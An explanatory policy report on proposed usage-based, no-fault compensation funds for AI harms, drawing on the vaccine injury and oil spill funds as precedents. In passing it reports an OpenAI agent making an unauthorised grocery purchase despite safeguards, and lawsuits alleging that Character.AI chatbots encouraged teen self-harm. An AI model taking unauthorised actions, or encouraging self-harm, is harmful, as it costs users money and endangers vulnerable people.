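# Usage-based compensation funds for harms caused by AI

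## What is a usage-based compensation fund, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A usage-based compensation fund is a proposed way to pay people injured by artificial intelligence. AI developers would pay a small charge on every unit of AI they sell, so each developer's contribution would rise and fall with use of its systems. Because developers would pay in from the first sale, the money would be in place before an injury occurred. A public or industry body would hold the money, and injured people could apply to it for payment. Claimants would have to show that they had a covered injury and that an AI system caused it. The fund would be "no-fault", meaning that nobody would have to prove that a company was careless or that its product was defective.

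No-fault payment is an old idea. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) cites accident schemes in several countries for workplace, medical and other personal injuries. These schemes pay faster than courts and cost less to run. But their budgets are limited, so they typically cover only part of a loss that a successful lawsuit would cover in full.

Collecting the money in advance makes the promise of payment believable, and makes companies more willing to accept charges that vary with risk. But nobody knows whether a loss will occur, so administrators may collect more than they need. The alternative is to bill companies after a loss, but Erdélyi and Erdélyi note that this adds to any financial trouble the loss has already caused them.

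### From the user to the claimant

For example, a hospital might pay a developer for access to a language model. The hospital's software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call on another. The developer counts the tokens, the short pieces of text that the model reads and writes, as many developers already do for billing. Each quarter, the developer multiplies its token count by the levy per token and pays that amount into the fund. It will probably raise its prices to recover some of the money, in which case the hospital bears part of the charge. Tokens are one possible levy base, the quantity used to calculate the charge. Others are API calls, revenue and computing power.

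The fund pays its staff and the year's claims, then invests what is left as a reserve. If the model misstates a dose and a patient is harmed, the patient files a claim with medical records and evidence of what the model produced. Staff check the injury against a published list and pay the listed amount. If the hospital or the developer was at fault, the fund may then claim the money back from them. Some designs leave out this cost recovery, which lawyers call subrogation.

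In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a policy paper for the group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) argues that a fund for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) would need such a schedule of payments, with separate entries for harms like unauthorised purchases and business disruption. Haykel says administrators would only have to verify that harm occurred and that it falls in a covered category. But someone would still have to establish that the AI caused the harm, even if the fund does not consider fault.

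### An illustrative budget

Every input below is an assumption, chosen to make the arithmetic easy. None is an estimate of how much harm AI does.

| Item | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in one year | $600 million | Assumed |
| Administration | $60 million | Assumed |
| Addition to reserves | $140 million | Assumed |
| Total to collect | $800 million | Sum of the above |
| Tokens sold in the year | 4 × 10¹⁶ | Assumed |
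| Levy | 2 cents per million tokens | Total divided by tokens |

Dividing $800 million by 40 quadrillion tokens gives a levy of 2 cents per million tokens. A business that uses 50 million tokens a month would pay $1 a month. If the developer charges $2 per million tokens (also an assumption), the levy adds 1 percent to the price.

The result depends heavily on the guess about claims. If claims were ten times as high and nothing else changed, the total would be $6.2 billion and the levy 15.5 cents. If the number of tokens doubled with no more injuries, the levy would fall to 1 cent. The reserve is the main weakness because, at $140 million a year and ignoring interest, the fund would need about 71 years to save enough for a single $10 billion loss. Haykel calls the shortage of actuarial data, the claims records insurers use to set prices, a critical bottleneck because administrators without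 these data could leave the fund short or charge the industry far too much.

### Why a lawsuit may not pay

People injured by someone else's conduct ordinarily sue in tort, the area of law that covers wrongs even between parties with no contract. The usual ground is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who reads a text message and hits a cyclist is negligent. Some courts use a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant was negligent if the burden of a precaution, B, was smaller than the probability of the harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. If a $1 million filter would have removed a 1 percent chance of a $500 million loss, P × L is $5 million, which is more than the filter's cost, so leaving it out was negligent.

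With AI, the injured person rarely knows B, P or L. The developer holds the records of design choices and tests, and even the developer may not understand how the model works. Tran (2025) argues in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* that opacity and scattered responsibility can prevent a finding of liability even where the causal link is evident. Haykel adds that there is no settled standard of careful AI development, so courts have no baseline for judging anyone's conduct.

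It can also be unclear whom to sue, because one company trains a model, another builds it into a product, a third deploys it, and a user types the instruction. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that American law has few precedents on who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful its developer has to be.

When a claimant is partly to blame for a loss, the amount recovered can depend on where the claim is brought. In February 2025 Operator, an experimental agent from OpenAI, spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs. The reporter had logged Operator into an online grocery account but had never authorised a purchase. Suppose the sum had been $10,000 and a court had split the blame equally between reporter and developer. By Haykel's count of American share-of-fault rules, the reporter would recover nothing in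 five jurisdictions, where even 1 percent of the blame defeats a claim, and $5,000 in twelve states that reduce damages in proportion to blame. Another 33 states take a middle course, and the reporter would recover $5,000 in 23 of them and nothing in the other ten.

The same incident raises a harder problem, because OpenAI had built safeguards against exactly this kind of irreversible step and they failed. An agent can cause a loss even when its developer has taken reasonable care, and a negligence claim then fails however good the evidence is. Erdélyi and Erdélyi add that courts generally limit liability to harm the defendant could have foreseen, and that some machine-learning systems behave in ways that emerge only when they interact with their surroundings. No one could have foreseen the resulting harm in the legal sense.

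One possible solution is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one causes even after taking reasonable care. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) uses the standard example of a tiger's owner, who must pay for a mauling however good the cage was. Strict liability would solve the egg problem. It helps much less with the chain of companies, and on some readings it also covers only foreseeable harm.

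A lawsuit also cannot recover money that the defendant does not have. Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe. For example, a start-up with $50 million in assets that causes $500 million of harm would leave $450 million unpaid. Such a company also has too little incentive to prevent harm, since harm beyond the value of its assets costs it nothing.

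Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, shows how quickly an AI company's finances can weaken. Several families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged self-harm or contributed to teenagers' suicides. The company agreed to settle five of the cases in early 2026 and filed for bankruptcy that October, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). It had once announced a valuation of $1 billion. Its filing listed assets of between $50 million and $100 million and liabilities in the same range, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

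Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs, so the lawsuits were not the only cause of its bankruptcy, and perhaps not the main one. The filing also doesn't establish that any family will go unpaid. But a person who discovers an injury after a developer has collapsed has to seek payment alongside its other creditors. If the developer had paid a levy into a fund while it was operating, that money would already be out of its control and available to the claimant.

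### What happens to the incentive to be careful

Lawsuits compensate victims, but they also give companies a financial reason to be careful. A fund that pays everyone's claims can weaken that incentive. Economists call this problem moral hazard. People have less reason to take care when someone else will bear the cost, as when a driver with full theft insurance stops locking the car. Haykel worries that developers who can count on a collective pool will spend too little on safety research and testing their agents.

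A charge can affect a company's care level, which is how safely it carries out each unit of an activity, and its activity level, which is how much of the activity it does. For a delivery firm, these are how attentively its drivers drive and how many miles they cover. Negligence law encourages care but does little to limit mileage, since a careful firm owes nothing however far its vans travel. Strict liability encourages care and also discourages extra mileage, because each extra mile brings some chance of having to pay, even if the firm's drivers are careful.

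A flat levy, which charges everyone the same amount per token, can discourage use but gives developers no incentive to make their models safer. At 2 cents per million tokens, the effect on use would be slight. If one developer's filter halves the injuries its model causes and a rival has no filter, both pay the same rate. The incentive to build the filter has to come from a risk-rated levy, which varies with a company's safety record, from recovering costs from companies at fault, or from lawsuits that remain possible alongside the fund.

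### Taxes, insurance and wealth funds

Several current proposals also collect money from AI companies, and they are easy to confuse with a compensation fund.

A tax for general revenue may measure usage the same way, but the government decides later how to spend the money, and an injured person has no claim on it. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* describes the motive as fiscal, since governments rely heavily on taxing work and fear losing that revenue if AI displaces workers. A tax earmarked for a specific purpose is not necessarily a compensation fund either. For example, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covers an American proposal whose proceeds would go to job creation.

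Liability insurance is closer to a compensation fund because it also collects money before a loss and pays afterwards, but it pays the policyholder's legal debt. The injured person must first win or settle a claim against the policyholder, and so faces nearly all the obstacles described above. This is true even if the industry owns the insurer jointly, as *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes. The proposed mutual would enforce safety standards and have its members review one another's incidents, which might well prevent injuries, but victims would still have no right to payment unless they established liability.

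A wealth fund pays people as members of the public, whether or not AI has harmed them. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would place half the ownership of the largest American AI companies in such a fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion or so and would pay a first annual dividend of 5 percent, or $1,000 per person. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 for each of some 340 million people. Someone who lost a house through an AI system's error would receive the same $1,000 as a neighbour who lost nothing.

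As of early December 2026, no AI fund that combines no-fault payment, advance funding and a charge on use appears to be operating anywhere, so evidence on how a compensation fund works in practice has to come from other industries, chiefly the pools that cover vaccine injuries, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Recent political effort on AI has gone mostly into lawsuits. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Baker McKenzie explains that the European Commission left fault claims to national law when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. *Is Europe Ready for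 Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for European rules.

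## What does the vaccine injury fund show about paying without fault?

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which the US government has run since 1988, is the closest existing precedent for a usage-based compensation fund. Vaccine makers pay a fixed tax on every dose they sell into a trust fund, which compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Some proposals for AI funds use the programme as their model.

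### Why Congress created the fund

In the late 1970s and 1980s, sensational television coverage of vaccine injuries in children alarmed many parents, and families began suing doctors and vaccine makers. Much of the alarm concerned DPT, a vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis (whooping cough) and tetanus. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research group KFF, some makers left the market and the rest raised prices, which threatened the supply of childhood vaccines.

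Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, which gave families a simpler route to payment and protected vaccine makers from most lawsuits. Thompson, Orenstein and Hinman (2020), in *Performance of the United States Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, explain that Congress used separate public money for injuries from before October 1988, so the fund did not start with a backlog of old claims. The founders of an AI fund would also have to decide who pays for injuries that predate the levy.

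### A tax on every dose

The tax is 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A flu shot carries a 75-cent tax, and a dose of MMR, which prevents measles, mumps and rubella, carries $2.25. Every maker pays the same rate, whatever its safety record.

Thompson and colleagues report that Congress initially set the tax by each vaccine's estimated risk rather than at a flat rate: $4.56 a dose for DPT, $4.44 for MMR, 29 cents for oral polio vaccine and 6 cents for DT, which is DPT without the pertussis component. The tax on DPT was therefore 76 times the tax on DT. The rate depended on the type of vaccine, not the company, so a maker could not reduce its tax by producing a safer version of DPT. But if makers passed the tax on, buyers paid more for the riskier vaccines.

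The risk rating lasted about a decade. According to Relias Media's *Vaccine Prices Should Drop*, President Clinton's fiscal 1998 budget recommended a flat 51 cents per dose, partly because the programme had by then decided most of the old claims. Congress settled on 75 cents per disease in 1997, which made the tax on DPT only one and a half times the tax on DT. Congress has not changed the rate since, so inflation has steadily reduced its real value.

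Data from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that helps run the programme, show how far the tax now departs from risk. The first, third and fourth columns of figures below come from applying the tax rule and simple division to the counts in HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The counts cover decided petitions filed between 2006 and 2024.

| Vaccine | Tax per dose | Petitions compensated | Compensated per million doses | Tax due per compensated petition |
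|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | $0.75 | 8,289 | 3.1 | $246,000 |
| Tdap (tetanus, diphtheria, pertussis) | $2.25 | 1,038 | 2.6 | $882,000 |
| HPV | $0.75 | 223 | 1.3 | $597,000 |
| MMR | $2.25 | 169 | 1.2 | $1.95 million |
| Hepatitis A | $0.75 | 89 | 0.4 | $2.11 million |

Flu and hepatitis A vaccines carry the same tax, but flu vaccine leads to more than eight times as many compensated petitions per dose. MMR carries three times the tax on flu vaccine and leads to fewer than half as many compensated petitions per dose. A proper risk rating would also need the cost of each vaccine's claims, since many flu claims are for shoulder injuries, which tend to bring smaller awards. Still, it's hard to see any relation between the current tax and the frequency of injury.

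### From petition to payment

A claimant files a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the Secretary of Health and Human Services, and the vaccine's maker takes no part. HRSA's medical staff review the records, and Justice Department lawyers represent the government. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, then decides the case. The law allows at most eight special masters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

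The claimant still has to show that the vaccine probably caused the injury. The easier of two ways is to use the Vaccine Injury Table, an official list of injuries for each vaccine and the period in which the first symptoms of each must appear. The current table covers 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine. If a claimant's injury and its timing match an entry, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves that something else did.

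Anyone whose injury is not in the table has to prove causation directly. The courts ask for a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and injury. Claimants usually have to hire medical experts to show this, and the government may hire its own.

A successful claimant can recover medical costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. The payment for a death is also $250,000. Congress set both amounts in the 1980s and never indexed them to inflation. The fund also pays the claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails, provided the claimant brought it in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Lawyers may not take a share of the award.

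The table makes claims much easier to prove, so it matters who controls it. The Secretary can add or remove injuries after expert review and public comment. An early review by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, found that the health department had no clear and consistent method for making these changes. The department added shoulder injuries in 2017, then issued a rule removing them in January 2021, at the end of the first Trump administration. Two months later, under a new president, HHS (2021) proposed to rescind that rule. Shoulder injuries are still in the table, but a similar reversal could make claims much harder to prove for thousands of people.

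### Limits on suing manufacturers

Anyone who wants more than $1,000 from a vaccine maker or from the person who gave the injection must first file a petition with the programme. After the special master's decision, the claimant can accept the judgment and give up the right to sue, or reject it and go to court. A claimant can also withdraw the petition and sue if 240 days pass without a decision.

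In court, however, the 1986 Act bars claims over unavoidable side effects. The Supreme Court read this bar broadly in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), in which the parents of a girl who had seizures after a DPT dose argued that the maker should have sold a safer design. The Court held, six to two, that the Act rules out every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sotomayor dissented, warning that nobody would then ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs. Makers can still face claims over faulty manufacture or inadequate warnings, which is why *Dispelling Vaccine Legal Myths* describes their protection as partial.

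The ruling removed one of the main financial incentives to design safer vaccines, and the flat tax does not replace it. Any remaining incentive has to come from regulators, buyers or the company's reputation.

### The record since 1988

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Petitions filed, to 1 August 2026 | 30,096 | HRSA |
| Petitions decided | 26,670 | HRSA |
| Petitions compensated | 13,310 (49.9 percent of those decided) | HRSA |
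| Total paid, including lawyers' fees | $5.67 billion | HRSA |
| Average time to a decision | 2 to 3 years | HRSA |
| Petitions pending, 30 September 2025 | More than 3,400 | Congressional Research Service |
| Fund balance, 30 September 2025 | $4.66 billion | KFF |

The overall success rate of about half combines two very different periods. KFF calculates that 28 percent of petitions decided in fiscal years 2006 to 2015 succeeded, compared with 77 percent in the following decade. The addition of shoulder injuries explains part of the rise. The earlier decade also included thousands of petitions that blamed vaccines for autism. The special masters heard test cases, found no credible evidence of a link, and dismissed the rest.

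A payment does not establish that a vaccine caused an injury. HRSA says that about 60 percent of awards come from settlements in which the health department has not concluded that the vaccine was responsible. Of the 11,050 petitions compensated from 2006 to 2024, the government settled 6,506 and conceded 4,010, while special masters and judges decided the other 534, or about 5 percent. So the number of awards is a poor measure of how much harm vaccines do, and an AI fund that settled doubtful claims would produce equally ambiguous data.

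The fund is financially strong and may hold more than it needs. In fiscal 2025 it received $363 million, including $131 million from the tax and $169 million from interest, and spent $314 million. At that rate of spending, the balance would last almost 15 years with no further income. Thompson and colleagues estimated in 2020 that about $1 billion would be a conservative reserve for claims already filed. The surplus is the over-collection that Erdélyi and Erdélyi warned about, but it has also allowed the tax to stay at its 1997 level.

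Yet a large expansion of the table would use up the surplus. The programme dismissed 4,342 petitions in fiscal 2011 and 2012, largely autism claims. If it had paid $1 million on each (an assumption, at the top of the range for average awards over most of the programme's history), the total would have been $4.3 billion, nearly all of today's balance. Under section 9510 of the Internal Revenue Code, the programme can pay these claims only from the trust fund, so no other money would automatically cover a shortfall.

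### Delay and lawyers

Congress wanted a quicker and less hostile process than a lawsuit, but the average wait is two to three years, at least three times the 240 days after which a claimant may withdraw. People filed 1,301 petitions in fiscal 2025, 62 percent more than ten years earlier, while the limit of eight special masters stayed the same. More than 3,400 petitions are pending, which is more than two and a half years of work at about 1,300 decisions a year.

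In *A Dose of Reality for Specialized Courts*, Engstrom (2015) used nearly three decades of material on the vaccine injury programme to predict how special courts for medical malpractice would perform. She found that the programme's procedural innovations had "largely failed to expedite adjudications" or to make compensation decisions more rational. This is partly because some questions of causation are difficult in any forum, whether or not fault matters, and partly because lawyers on both sides continue to fight over them. Engstrom concludes that this adversarial behaviour is inescapable.

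HRSA's payment records since then support the same conclusion. In fiscal 2015, claimants' lawyers received $21 million, or 9 percent of what the fund paid out in awards and fees. In fiscal 2025, they received $64 million, or 31 percent. Their share rose partly because awards were smaller, since a shoulder injury costs much less than lifelong care for a disabled child. But fees also tripled while the number of awards only doubled.

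These findings qualify the favourable record of no-fault schemes abroad. Engstrom doubts that results from countries like New Zealand would carry over to the United States, where claimants' lawyers are better funded and social services do less to support injured people. New Zealand also had fewer than 100 arguably serious malpractice claims a year when it adopted its scheme.

Thompson and colleagues are much more positive, calling the programme a successful model because of its stable finances, low administrative costs and continued high rates of immunisation, though they acknowledge that nobody can observe what would have happened without it. The two assessments are compatible, because Engstrom judges the programme by its speed and consistency, while Thompson and colleagues judge it mainly by its solvency and the supply of vaccines. Law professor Dorit Reiss argued in *"A Dose of Reality"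 Does Not Support Abolishing the VICP* (2015) that Engstrom's findings are no reason to end the programme. That seems right, since a slow fund may still be better for claimants than a lawsuit they would probably lose.

### The separate programme for COVID-19 vaccines

Claims over COVID-19 vaccines go to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 2005 for vaccines, drugs and other products used in public health emergencies. It is also a no-fault scheme, but Congress funds it through annual appropriations instead of a tax.

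Claimants have far fewer rights. Health department staff decide the claims internally, with no hearing, judge or appeal to a court. The programme does not pay for lawyers, and people generally have only one year from receiving the product to file. There is no injury table for COVID-19 vaccines, so each claimant must supply compelling medical evidence that the vaccine caused the injury. According to GAO, the programme generally pays only after the claimant has sought coverage from health insurers and other payers. Most claimants cannot sue the maker afterwards.

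By 1 June 2026 the programme had decided 8,004 claims and found 149 of them (1.9 percent) eligible, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). It had paid 90. KFF found that about three-quarters of the payments were under $10,000. Neither this programme nor the older one requires proof of fault, yet the success rate is 2 percent here and 50 percent in the older programme. Differences in the standard of proof, the injury table, the filing deadline and payment for lawyers plausibly account for much of that gap. The comparison is imperfect, because the programmes handle different products and HRSA rejected some CICP claims for missing medical records.

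### Changes proposed in 2025 and 2026

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, promised in 2025 to overhaul the main programme and alleged, without evidence, that it was corrupt. He has argued for covering more injuries, including autism, and his allies have suggested adding as many as 300 conditions to the programme's table of covered injuries. In objections published by George Washington University, scholars warn that one petition to add conditions would allow a huge number of unjustified claims and delay payment to people with strong ones.

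The health department is preparing an injury table for COVID-19 vaccines under the countermeasures programme. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reported that the department expected to propose the table in November 2026, but it had apparently not done so by early December.

In July 2026, Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, introduced a bill to modernise the main programme. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would:

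- raise the tax from 75 cents to $2.20
- raise the limits for death and for pain and suffering to $600,000
- require at least ten special masters
- extend the filing deadline from three years to five
- bring COVID-19 vaccines into the programme

If makers sold the same number of taxable doses, the new rate would raise about $384 million a year, more than the fund spent in fiscal 2025. The Adult Vaccine Access Coalition (AVAC, 2026) supports the bill because it would also cover vaccines that the government recommends only for adults. A version introduced in the previous Congress did not advance.

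Bills from Senator Rand Paul and Representative Paul Gosar would instead let people choose between the programme and suing the vaccine's maker directly, according to a statement from the Republican Liberty Caucus (2026), which supports the bills.

### What keeps vaccines safe without lawsuits

The vaccine programme does little to reward careful manufacturers, but regulators limit what they can sell. The Food and Drug Administration must license a vaccine before it goes on sale. Researchers test childhood vaccines in controlled trials and monitor them after approval, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*. A maker also needs the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to recommend its vaccine for routine use, and losing that recommendation could cost it far more than any levy.

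Officials can also learn about dangers from claims. Between 2006 and 2010, staff noticed a growing number of petitions about shoulder injuries, which can occur when someone injects a vaccine too high or too deep and hits the tissue under the shoulder muscle. An expert review then found convincing evidence that injections could cause such damage, and officials began teaching people how to avoid it. Manufacturers collectively pay for these injuries through the tax, although the vaccine's contents don't cause them. An AI fund could likewise end up charging developers when hospitals, banks and other businesses use their models badly.

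In 1996, federal advisers recommended raising the levy by 5 cents per vaccine component to fund safety research, and a year later they asked for permission to spend some of the trust fund on safety work. Thompson and colleagues report that neither change happened. The fund therefore collects useful information about injuries but has no budget of its own for preventing them.

The good safety record of vaccines is weak evidence that a flat levy is harmless, because strict regulation has accompanied the liability shield throughout. Regulators may have put the pressure on manufacturers to be careful that lawsuits would otherwise have provided. A government that copied the tax and the shield for AI, without anything like vaccine licensing, could not assume it would get the same result.

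### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A vaccine is a standard product, and clinics give the version that regulators approved. But a developer can change an AI model overnight, so licensing one version would not guarantee much about the next. Customers can also connect a model to tools that its developer never tested.

Doses are also a better measure of risk than most units of AI use. Each dose goes into one person, and makers report how many they distribute. A million tokens might be one long programming job or several hundred conversations about medication, and these uses could carry very different risks of injury.

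The injury table works because researchers have studied a small number of vaccines for decades and know roughly which injuries follow them and how soon. AI systems can contribute to financial losses, wrongful arrests, medical errors and suicides, often alongside several human decisions, and no comparable research exists to support presumptions about causation. At first, most claimants to an AI fund would probably have to prove causation individually, which is the type of claim the vaccine programme handles worst.

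The political bargain is also different. Congress protected vaccine makers because companies were abandoning products that public health depended on. Anyone proposing the same protection for AI developers would need evidence that lawsuits were driving useful products off the market.

Vaccine injuries happen a few at a time. In its costliest year, fiscal 2017, the programme paid $282 million in awards and fees, about 6 percent of the fund's current balance. A single faulty AI model could harm many people at once, and the vaccine fund has never had to pay for a disaster like that.

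## How do oil spill funds pay victims and still hold polluters liable?

A single oil spill can harm tens of thousands of people, and two long-running schemes pay for such spills. The United States has the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, financed for most of its existence by a tax on each barrel of oil. Another 123 countries belong to the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), which charge companies for each tonne of oil they receive by sea.

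Unlike the vaccine programme, the oil schemes leave the polluter liable. Their funds cover what the polluter cannot pay, refuses to pay or does not legally owe, and can then try to get some of the money back.

### The American fund

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which put money into a trust fund that Congress had created in 1986. The Act also makes the owner or operator of a ship, pipeline or rig strictly liable for cleanup costs, damage to natural resources, damaged property and lost earnings. The only defences are an act of God, an act of war and the conduct of certain third parties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

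Suppose a spill closes a fishing ground and a boat owner loses a season's income. The boat owner first sends a claim to the polluter. If the polluter rejects it, or has not settled after 90 days, the boat owner can sue or apply to the fund, which the Coast Guard runs. An applicant to the fund must prove the loss and its connection to the spill, but not fault. After the fund pays, the government can claim the money back from the polluter, and whatever it recovers returns to the fund. The fund also pays for federal cleanup as soon as a spill happens, and it covers spills whose source nobody can identify.

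The polluter's liability usually has a limit, which for a tanker depends on its size. Companies that run large ships must prove, normally with insurance, that they can pay up to that limit, so a small shipping company is less likely to be judgment-proof. But the limit does not apply if the spill resulted from gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of federal safety rules, or if the company fails to report the spill or refuses to help clean it up.

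A polluter that pays more than its liability limit can ask the fund for the difference. For example, a tanker owner with a $100 million limit might spend $160 million on a spill. If the limit applies, the owner can claim $60 million from the fund. If the spill resulted from a breach of safety rules, the owner bears the whole $160 million.

### A tax that keeps lapsing

The oil spill tax started at 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and had reached 9 cents by 2017. Every payer faced the same rate, whatever its spill record. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 until 2006, again in 2019, and most recently on 31 December 2025. The latest lapse cut the total federal petroleum tax for 2026 from 27 cents a barrel to 18, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026). The remaining 18 cents funds toxic waste cleanup. The oil spill tax was still lapsed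 in mid-2026, according to The Tax Adviser.

When the oil spill tax lapses, refiners and importers save more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year, according to Argus Media's *US Congress allows oil spill tax to expire*.

The fund can manage without the tax for now. Its balance grew from $485 million in fiscal 2006 to $9.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2024. That year it earned $362 million in interest, which is more than Congress has recently spent from it each year, according to the Congressional Research Service. It is also due to receive $76 million a year until 2031 from a penalty over the Deepwater Horizon spill. Like the vaccine fund, it has a surplus, but Congress has been less careful to keep its tax in place.

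The fund may spend at most $1.5 billion on any one spill, including at most $750 million for damage to natural resources. Congress raised both limits by half in late 2022. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§9509 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund*, if the fund cannot cover every claim, it pays them in full in the order in which officials finally decide them. The government may not pay claims against the fund from any other source. A claimant with a complicated loss could therefore receive nothing because simpler claims were decided first and paid in full.

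The tax and the fund also define oil differently. In 2011 the IRS concluded that crude from oil sands was not taxable, but the fund still covers spills of it. An AI fund could have the same problem if, for example, it charged a levy on API calls but also covered harms from models that people run on their own computers.

### Deepwater Horizon

The fund's limits hardly mattered in the largest spill it has handled. In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and the well released more than 100 million gallons of oil. At the time, the operator of an offshore well had to pay all cleanup costs but at most $75 million for other damage. BP, the well's operator, agreed not to rely on that limit. In 2014 a federal judge found BP grossly negligent, which is one of the grounds for removing the limit.

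BP and the other companies involved paid about $67 billion, in 2018 dollars. Federal agencies drew on the fund for their part of the response, and the government billed the companies for these costs. At the time, the fund could spend no more than $1 billion on a single spill. The Congressional Research Service explains that the companies' payments did not count towards this cap because they went directly to responders and victims.

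Liability worked well here because BP was unusually rich. A company with only $1 billion would have run out of money long before the end, and today's fund could have added at most $1.5 billion. Together they would have covered less than 4 percent of the bill.

### The international funds

The international system has three layers. The tanker's owner is strictly liable up to a limit that rises with the ship's size. If that is not enough, the 1992 Fund pays, and a Supplementary Fund can pay more in the 34 countries that have joined it. The limits in the table come from Britannia P&I's *IOPC Funds Amended Guidance for Members States on definition of Ship* (2026), a notice from a mutual insurer of ships. They are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit based on several major currencies. The conversions use the December 2025 rate.

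| Layer | Who pays | Total available for one spill, including lower layers |
|---|---|---|
| Shipowner's liability | The shipowner's insurer | Up to 89.77 million SDR (£92 million) |
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil by sea | 203 million SDR (£208 million) |
| Supplementary Fund | Oil receivers in participating countries | 750 million SDR (£767 million) |

The owner of a small tanker can owe very little under these rules. When the Terranova sank in Manila Bay in 2024, its owner's liability was limited to 4.51 million SDR. Under a voluntary industry agreement, the owner and its insurer will reimburse the 1992 Fund until their contribution reaches 20 million SDR. Shipowners and oil receivers also review how they split the cost of claims and have agreed to correct the split if either side has borne more than 60 percent, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime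 Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year has to contribute. The charge per tonne is the total the fund needs to collect divided by the tonnes that all contributors received. In November 2025, the 1992 Fund decided to collect £8 million for its general budget on 1.445 billion tonnes, or about 0.55 pence a tonne. A refinery that received 10 million tonnes would pay £55,355.

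The general budget covers only the first 4 million SDR of each spill. For larger spills, the fund sets up a separate account and bills contributors after the accident (IOPC Funds, 2025). These bills are retrospective premiums, which members of a pool owe only after a loss. The same refinery would owe another £104,126 for the spill from the Marine Honour, a fuel tanker that a dredger struck in Singapore in 2024. Including two older spills, it would owe about £236,000 in total for the year, assuming it received the same amount of oil in every relevant year.

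That is roughly 0.3 pence a barrel. The American tax was about 20 times higher, partly because it was also building a reserve and paying for federal spill programmes.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi saw a risk that billing after a loss would add to the polluter's financial trouble. The oil system mostly avoids this because it bills refineries, which didn't own the ship. It calculates each bill from the oil a company received in the year before the accident, so nobody can escape by importing less afterwards. An AI fund that billed developers after a disaster would be more likely to add to the responsible developer's financial trouble, because that developer might also be one of the largest contributors.

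When a spill account closes, contributors get back whatever is left, with interest.

| Spill | Collected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Nakhodka (1997) | £78.0 million | £38.3 million |
| Erika (1999) | £118.0 million | £51.2 million |
| Prestige (2002) | £119.0 million | Account still open |
| Hebei Spirit (2007) | £131.5 million | £7.3 million |

The refunds can take a long time. Contributors paid for the Erika spill between 2000 and 2003 and received their refunds in 2012 and 2014. But the 1992 Fund hasn't accumulated billions of pounds that it may never need.

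### A spill with no known owner

In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized and sank off Tobago, spilling an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil. A lawsuit would have been close to useless. The barge had no insurer, and investigators have not established who owned it. Authorities in Angola arrested the tug Solo Creed that May in connection with other matters, but it escaped in November and was still at large at the end of 2025.

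The 1992 Fund still compensated victims. By the end of 2025, it had received 357 claims worth $48.5 million and had paid about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (roughly US$6.5 million), according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). This case is probably the most useful precedent for AI systems that nobody can trace to a solvent company, such as an agent that an anonymous user runs on a freely downloadable model. The fund's weakness here is that whoever owned the barge has so far paid nothing, and law-abiding oil receivers have paid instead. The fund's director has warned of the risk from the growing "dark fleet" of unsafe and uninsured tankers.

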